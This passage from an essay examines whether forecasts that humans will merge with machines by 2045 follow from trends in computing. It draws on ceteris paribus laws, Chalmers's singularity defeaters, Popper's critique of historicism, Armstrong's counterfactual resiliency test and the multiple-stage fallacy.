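Meanwhile, output per person had roughly doubled, and Lanier agrees that technology and productivity had kept improving exponentially. He suggests several reasons why the prediction failed anyway, including greater inequality and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit. In *Working towards the Millennium*, Magill also thinks the futurists were roughly right about how much wealth technology could create, but wrong to assume everyone would share it equally.

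The essay also predicted that a "symbiotic link between the brain and a computer-memory" might be at the experimental stage by 2000. This was partly right. By then researchers had implanted electrodes that let a paralyzed man move a cursor, though nobody had connected a brain to a computer's memory. The forecast did fairly well because it was about an experiment, not about how many people would want the device.

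Guesses about what people want can overestimate or underestimate demand. Time quoted skeptics who were sure that remote shopping would be feasible but would flop, because women liked to get out of the house and handle the goods. Online shopping is now routine for both women and men. The surveys in which most people refuse a brain chip could prove just as misleading, although they asked people directly instead of guessing what they wanted.

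### Forecasts that are still open

Several forecasts about AI and the human body have target dates in the next twenty years. Most are vague enough to cause the same disputes as Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. If most people wore AI headsets in 2045, for example, someone could count them as merged, much as Kurzweil counted phones in jacket pockets as computers in clothing. Only the bet with Kapor has agreed rules. Each of the other tests below would make its forecast possible to check, though the forecasters didn't set these tests themselves.

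| Forecast | Due | A fair test |
|---|---|---|
| People talk with their AIs mainly by thinking (Bashkansky) | About 2028 | Regular users of AI send more messages through brain interfaces than by typing or speaking |
| A computer passes the Turing test (Kurzweil) | 2029 | The rules of his bet with Kapor |
| Most people have implants that improve their senses, memory or thinking (Kurzweil, 1999) | End of 2029 | More than half of adults in a large country have one |
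| Life expectancy grows by more than a year every year (Kurzweil) | 2029 | National life tables show it for several years in a row |
| Brain interfaces that need no surgery are part of daily life (Vogels) | About 2030 | Tens of millions of healthy people use one every day to control a device or communicate |
| The cloud extends people's neocortex (Kurzweil) | End of 2039 | Healthy people with a brain link reason better than similar people who use the same AI on a screen |
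| Humans merge with machines (Kurzweil) | 2045 | A large share of healthy people do part of their thinking through direct links to the brain, or as machines |

Kurzweil has a good chance of being right about the Turing test, but almost no chance of being right about implants in the 2020s. The outcome of Vogels's forecast is less certain, because headsets could spread much faster than anything that requires surgery. The cloud link forecast is harder to fulfill, since a device that only delivered a chatbot's answers a little faster probably wouldn't count.

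## Does merger follow if the trends continue and other things are equal?

Merger doesn't follow from the three trends, even if all of them continue for decades. That conclusion also requires assumptions about people and brains, which the phrase "other things being equal" makes easy to overlook. The claim that merger will follow if other things are equal can be true, false or empty, depending on which other things the speaker means.

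"Other things are equal" translates the Latin *ceteris paribus*. Economists have long used the phrase to study one cause at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces the practice back to 1295. In an English example from 1662, William Petty supposed that a man could bring an ounce of silver from Peru to London in the time it took him to produce a bushel of corn, which made an ounce of silver the natural price of a bushel. If easier mines yielded two ounces for the same work, corn would cost twice as much silver, "caeteris paribus." Harvests and wars also move the price of corn, but Petty set them aside to isolate the effect of easier mining.

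The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes two meanings of "other things being equal". A comparative clause holds other factors fixed, as in the claim that, other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to crash. The road may be icy, as long as it is equally icy for both drivers. An exclusive clause assumes that disturbing factors are absent. The claim that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, describes a planet that only the sun attracts, because another planet's pull would bend the orbit even if it were constant. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright suggests that "other things being right" would be a better name for this kind of clause.

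An exclusive clause is definite if it lists the disturbing factors it rules out, and indefinite if it rules out all disturbing factors without listing them. "Other things being equal, birds can fly" is indefinite, because nobody could list every injury, deformity and cage that might keep a bird from flying.

### A likelier merger can still be unlikely

Read comparatively, the claim is that cheaper computing makes merger likelier than it would otherwise be:

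P(merger | computing keeps getting cheaper, Z) > P(merger | it stops getting cheaper, Z),

where Z stands for the factors held fixed. A rise from 2% to 10% satisfies this. Merger would be five times as likely as before, and there would still be a 90% chance that it never happened. A rise from 0.02% to 0.1% would satisfy it too.

A confident forecast of merger needs a much larger increase in the odds. The trend multiplies the odds by about 5.4 when it raises the probability from 2% (odds of 1 to 49) to 10% (1 to 9). Starting from 2%, it would have to multiply them by 49 to reach an even chance and by 441 to reach 90%. Someone who already thought merger was fairly likely would need a much smaller increase, but that starting probability has to come from evidence about brains and people.

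Researchers can often test a comparative claim without knowing what the other factors are. They split a group at random, change one thing for half of it, and rely on chance to balance the other factors. Nobody can vary the price of computing across civilizations this way, so the claim about merger has to rest on an account of how cheaper computing would bring it about. Part of that account is sound, since cheaper computing improves the software that decodes brain signals and gives people a more capable machine to connect to.

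### The trends change the other things

Schurz's comparative clause holds fixed only factors that the cause under study doesn't influence. This includes the brain's tendency to scar around electrodes, but not jobs, laws or the value of an implant, because cheap AI changes all three. Petty's example has the same complication. American silver also paid for Spain's wars and for trade with China, which affected prices too, so an economist who held them fixed would have missed part of the effect of cheap silver.

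Cheap AI could reduce demand for implants by doing the work people would have wanted them for, or increase it by making quicker human supervisors more valuable. Governments might restrict brain links because they fear what a capable AI could do through them, or approve them sooner because AI had made trials more informative. It isn't obvious which effects would be stronger.

The value of an implant is especially sensitive to changes in the alternatives, because it depends on how much the implant adds to the next best one. Suppose using an AI through a brain link is worth 100 units to someone, and using the same AI on a screen is worth 80. The link adds 20. If better AI doubled both values, the link would add 40. But if the AI became so good at working from a short instruction that the screen was worth 195 and the link 200, the link would add only 5, even though both had improved.

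Cheaper computing could make merger less likely overall. As an example with invented figures, if it raised the chance of a safe, powerful brain link from 10% to 40% but lowered the chance that a large share of healthy people would want one from 50% to 10%, the chance of both would fall from 5% to 4%. If the chance that people would want a link instead rose to 60%, the chance of both would rise to 24%.

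If we avoid this difficulty by holding jobs, laws and the value of an implant at today's levels, our claim is about a world with the computers of 2045 and the labor market of 2026, which the trends themselves make very unlikely.

### When does "unless something interferes" mean anything?

Kurzweil predicts that merger will happen, a much stronger claim than that it will become more likely, so he needs the exclusive reading. With a definite clause, the claim is that humans will merge with machines if the trends continue and five conditions hold. The first four are the linking premises: brain interfaces keep pace with computers, devices keep moving closer to people until they are inside them, joining with AI offers something that using it doesn't, and a large share of healthy people accept the connection. The fifth is that no disaster or ban prevents it.

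This version is clear and probably true, but it is true mainly because its conditions already assume most of what it predicts. They require that a good link exists, that it offers something a screen can't, and that a large share of healthy people already want it.

Without a list of which other things must be equal, the claim faces a dilemma that the philosopher Marc Lange set out in 1993 and credited to Carl Hempel. If the claim is a strict law, it is probably false, since a single civilization with cheap computers and no merger would refute it. If it means that merger will come unless something interferes, it may mean only that merger will either come or not. If nobody has merged by 2045, a defender could blame scar tissue around implants, regulators, or unexpectedly good headsets, so no outcome would ever count against the claim.

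Kurzweil's own condition, that people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, is almost this open. Failing to build a working link would count as not meeting the scientific challenge, and widespread refusal to use one would count as not meeting the social challenge. His dates make the forecast easier to check, but if 2045 passes without a merger, he could still say under this condition that his reasoning was sound and that people didn't meet the challenges.

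Philosophers have proposed several ways out of the dilemma, but most do little to support the case for merger. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compare an open-ended clause to a check written against a bank account. Whoever makes the claim promises to explain every exception by a factor for which there is independent evidence. If merger failed because of scarring, pathologists could see the scars under a microscope, and the promise would be kept. But such promises are too easy to keep. John Earman and John Roberts point out that "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity" would pass, because the molecular structure of a wooden ball explains why it doesn't conduct. The claim that cheaper computing leads people to live underwater would also pass, because their need for air explains why they haven't moved there.

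John Stuart Mill thought that laws describe tendencies. A rising balloon still tends to fall, but the air around it overcomes that tendency. Cheap computing might likewise tend toward merger even if merger never happens. Physicists can predict where a balloon goes by adding up the forces on it, but nobody has a similar rule for combining the effects of chip prices and fear of surgery to predict whether people will merge with machines.

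James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock ask whether a relationship keeps holding when something changes the quantities in it. For example, an equation for how water makes a plant grow can be useful even though it fails in a flood, but it has to work for at least two amounts of water. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, and no enhancing implant is on the market yet. Computing could still be below some threshold, but so far the relationship between cheaper computing and merger hasn't held over any range.

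Other philosophers take "other things are equal" to mean "normally." Birds normally fly, and anyone can check this by counting how many do. Schurz adds that we should expect such regularities in living things because natural selection favors animals whose bodies usually work. We can't check whether civilizations with cheap computers normally merge with machines, because we know of only one such civilization and don't yet know whether it will.

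*Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange 2002) argues that an open-ended clause such as "other things being equal" has a definite meaning when people share an understanding of what belongs in it. For example, only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown unusual gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that." A historian who found a new exception could compare it with those on the list.

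Lange contrasts this with a runner, Jones, who says he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. A muddy track or an injured leg may be a reasonable excuse for failing. But if Jones fails on a dry track in good health and blames the race for being on the third Sunday in March, his "other things being equal" has no definite meaning. People have to be able to justify calling something a disturbance without first checking whether the predicted result occurred.

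Someone who forecasts merger can say now that a world war would break the condition that other things are equal. But if people turn out to be content with screens, the forecast is wrong, because it is partly a prediction about what people will want.

### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers included a clause of this kind in his 2010 paper on the singularity, by which he means runaway growth in machine intelligence. He argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI smarter than any human within decades of that, and AI far beyond human level within decades more. He adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He doesn't count everything that would stop a singularity as a defeater,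 because that would make his conclusion "near-trivial."

The definition works because it separates having a capacity from using it. Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favorable. A nuclear war would be a defeater, since it could stop people from using a capacity they had. But suppose each generation of AI could improve on the last by only half as much as before, by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began. This would show that the capacity had never existed, so it would refute the argument. Chalmers admits that the distinction is not always clear, since a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a limit on the capacity itself.

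The claim about merger can take the same form: humans will merge with machines, absent defeaters. A war or a worldwide ban would be a defeater. If brain tissue damaged every implant, that wouldn't be a defeater, because people would lack the capacity to merge. Anyone who defends the claim has to show that people will have this capacity, and chip prices are only part of the evidence they need.

Disinclination is harder to transfer from the singularity to merger. Chalmers thinks it is the most likely kind of defeater for the singularity, though far from certain. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter agrees that it is the most likely defeater but calls it "not very" likely, because market forces are politically hard to resist, as the long struggle over climate policy shows. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus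 was that the US government wouldn't block such AI, because another country might then build it first.

These arguments work for superintelligence because a single determined builder might be enough to create it. Merger, as defined here, requires a large share of healthy people to take part, so it won't happen if most of them decline, however eager a few companies are. A forecast of superintelligence can therefore set disinclination aside and still be very informative, but anyone who does the same when forecasting merger is assuming one of the linking premises.

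Competition could still change people's minds. An army or a bank whose staff had implants might force its rivals to follow, but only if people with implants outperformed people who used the same AI without them.

Merger might also be brief. Hutter expects enhancement through human-computer interfaces to be viable only temporarily, because the artificial part of the mind would keep growing until the biological brain was superfluous. This would still count as merger under the definition used here if the person survived as a machine, but it would be closer to replacement if the machine merely kept running without the brain.

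The journal that published Chalmers's paper later ran 26 responses. In one, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that a catastrophe was likely, in which case the singularity would never come even if Chalmers's conclusion was true. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, disputes part of Prinz's reasoning but says he is "happy enough with the limited conclusion." He had wanted anyone who rejected the singularity to say which premise was wrong, and by his count three of the seven wholehearted skeptics engaged with the arguments in detail. People who argue about merger would also benefit from saying which premise they dispute.

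### Popper on trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued against forecasting history from its trends. He criticized historicism, the belief that history follows laws or trends that lead to certain outcomes, and used Marxism as his main example.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that neither conditional nor unconditional predictions could rest on trends alone. A trend describes what has happened in a particular place and time and can stop or reverse when conditions change, whereas a law of nature applies everywhere and yields predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen." Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society has none of these properties.

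In a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes, Popper writes that explained trends exist but last only as long as certain conditions do. For example, Marx saw a trend toward the accumulation of machinery and other means of production, but Popper thought it would hardly continue in a population shrinking fast. He says that people who believe in a trend too firmly can't imagine the conditions under which it would disappear.

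He adds that history has run only once, and compares studying it to watching a single caterpillar. Careful measurements of the caterpillar's growth wouldn't reveal that it was going to become a butterfly. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because sixty years of shrinking computers don't show that computers will next move inside the skull, and the absence of implants in healthy people so far doesn't show that there will never be any.

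Several writers have applied Popper's argument to the singularity. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, criticizes Kurzweil's predictions as historicist. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* is more moderate, and places speculation about the singularity on the border between what Popper called prophecy and technological prediction. In Popper's example, saying that a typhoon is coming is prophecy, because nobody can prevent it, while saying how a shelter must be built to withstand one is technological prediction, which people can act on. "An implant must not scar the tissue around it if it is to last for decades" is a technological prediction, but "humans will merge with machines by 2045" sounds much more like prophecy.

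The best reply is that a forecaster who knows what causes a trend can project it for as long as the causes last. The causes of the trend in computing are fairly well known. Nordmann (2008) says in *Singular Simplicity*, a hostile account of the singularity, that Moore's law succeeded partly because chip makers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. These causes can weaken, but people can measure them and see a decline coming. Popper also seems too strict about trends that nobody fully understands, since Farmer and Lafond forecast costs well using little more than past prices.

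Nordmann's main objection is that singularity enthusiasts take the growth rate of computing and apply it to nanotechnology, biology and the study of the mind, which he calls extrapolating an extrapolation. He gives the example of brain interfaces, which let people send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, by 2006. Enthusiasts said that if progress continued at this rate, brain communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

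Two data points can support almost any date. At eight bits a letter, speech at 160 words a minute is about 6,400 bits a minute. The rate would reach that around 2013 if it kept growing twentyfold every four years, but around 2675 if it kept growing by 9.5 bits a minute each year. By 2023, the fastest speech implant had reached about half the speed of a narrator. The forecast was wrong, but less absurd than Nordmann made it sound. He thought the critical limit was the great concentration needed to send each bit, but researchers later avoided much of that effort by decoding attempts to speak.

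Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean making it now. Merger depends on discoveries about the brain, so this seems to count against any dated forecast. But people can sometimes predict that a problem will be solved without knowing how. Chip makers did so for decades, drawing on a long record of solving similar problems. There is no such record for a link that lets a healthy brain use outside computing as its own.

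### The same computers with different brains

Armstrong, who organized the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, turned the kind of imagining Popper recommended into a test. *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* applies it to models that extend past trends without explaining them. The tester imagines other ways the world could plausibly have been. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency*, a model must be flawed if its inputs could easily have stayed the same while the outcome changed, or if the outcome could have stayed the same while the inputs changed.

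Armstrong's introductory example is a person who believes that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther posted his 95 theses in 1517. An asteroid strike in the English Channel would have ruined the prediction without changing the date of Luther's theses. The believer would protest that "unless an asteroid hits" was obviously implied. Armstrong welcomes this protest because the believer is now starting to state the hidden conditions and argue about causes.

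Two worlds could have identical histories of computing, down to the price of every chip, and still differ in how feasible merger is. In one, brain tissue attacks any foreign object and walls it off within weeks. In the other, neurons grow onto electrodes and keep a clean connection for life. The second world isn't far-fetched, since living bone bonds firmly to titanium, which is why dental implants hold. Nobody could have learned about that bond from the price of titanium, and chip prices likewise don't show how brain tissue will respond to electrodes.

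Merger might be common by 2045 in the welcoming world and impossible with electrodes in the hostile one. A forecast based only on the computing trend would give the same date for both worlds, so it would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Even if computing stopped getting cheaper tomorrow, people in the welcoming world could still merge by connecting their brains to AI that already exists.

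Kurzweil could answer that people in the hostile world would find another way into the brain, perhaps with ultrasound or molecules. They might, but this answer relies on facts about physics and biology, so the price of computing isn't enough to show that merger follows.

Armstrong tested the widest form of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which puts biological evolution and human technology on a single accelerating curve, and he thinks it fails. A different climate or a few more asteroids would have shifted the early dates on the curve, and the supereruption of Toba in Indonesia, some 74,000 years ago, might have killed off humanity. Charles Babbage might have finished his mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Such changes would have altered the trend without making AI any easier or harder to build. Armstrong reaches the same conclusion about the economist Robin Hanson's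 model, which uses the timing of the agricultural and industrial revolutions to predict another leap in growth about three centuries after the industrial one.

Moore's law held up much better. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early, that silicon was scarce, or that nobody had discovered photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. None of these would clearly have stopped the trend, which has already continued through changes in the technology and in what people use computers for. He grants that something might disrupt it, but says we don't know what, because we don't really know what causes the trend.

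Commenters on the post objected that Armstrong had been too lenient toward Moore's law. One pointed out that an asteroid that killed half of humanity in 1985, or a worldwide conversion to Amish principles, would have ended Moore's law as well. Armstrong replied that he had used disasters to argue against Kurzweil because Kurzweil's timeline already contains many of them, and a model that is supposed to hold despite past disasters should also hold despite a few more.

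Another commenter thought that the verdicts depended on sample size. Moore's law had been through nearly 25 trials and Hanson's model about four, and anything with 25 successes would look robust. A different objection was that people can imagine impossible things. After a couple of million years of hunting and gathering, humans invented agriculture separately in at least seven places within a few thousand years, possibly because the last ice age had ended. If so, farming could not have begun far earlier, even though it is easy to imagine a world where it did. Armstrong concedes that the test is informal and subjective.

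This last objection could apply to the two kinds of brain. Bodies benefit from attacking foreign objects, so a brain that tolerated electrodes may never have been possible. But engineers don't yet know how far they can get around the brain's defenses, so a forecaster today has to treat both cases as possible. Researchers can find out which is true through experiments on tissue, but not from the history of chip prices.

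### How likely are all the conditions together?

Even generous odds for each condition can make a poor forecast. Suppose the trends continue, and each of the five conditions listed earlier has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. Small changes in confidence matter a great deal:

| Chance of each condition | Chance of all five |
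|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against this kind of calculation and calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy." Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. People are reluctant to give any stage a chance near 100%, they forget that success at one stage should raise their confidence in the next, and they ignore other ways of reaching the same outcome. In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. With a 50% chance at each, Trump would have had less than a 2% chance of the nomination, but he won it.

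Correlation can make a real difference. Imagine a 50% chance that AI transforms neuroscience. If it does, each of the five conditions has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. Each still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all five is now

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.44.

If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance that all of them hold would be 80%. A single change could also make one condition more likely and another less likely. For example, better AI could make brain links safer but less useful.

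Having more than one route to merger also raises its probability. Suppose an implant and a two-way headset each have a 64% chance of working well enough, independently of each other, and that both depend on the same three conditions about value, acceptance and the absence of disasters. The probability that at least one device works is 1 − 0.36², or 87%. Multiplying by 0.8³ for the shared conditions gives 45%, compared with 33% for a single route. The gain is modest because a second device doesn't help if a shared condition fails, for example if people don't want either device.

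Yudkowsky's warning doesn't cover the opposite error, in which a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this error even in professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations for any reason, and another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. Kurzweil's account of merger has the same appeal because each of its small steps is plausible.

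Merger can't be more likely than the least likely of its conditions. If there were only a 10% chance that a large share of healthy people would accept any kind of link, the chance of merger couldn't exceed 10%, no matter how strongly the conditions were correlated or how many devices worked. None of the percentages here is an estimate of how likely merger is.
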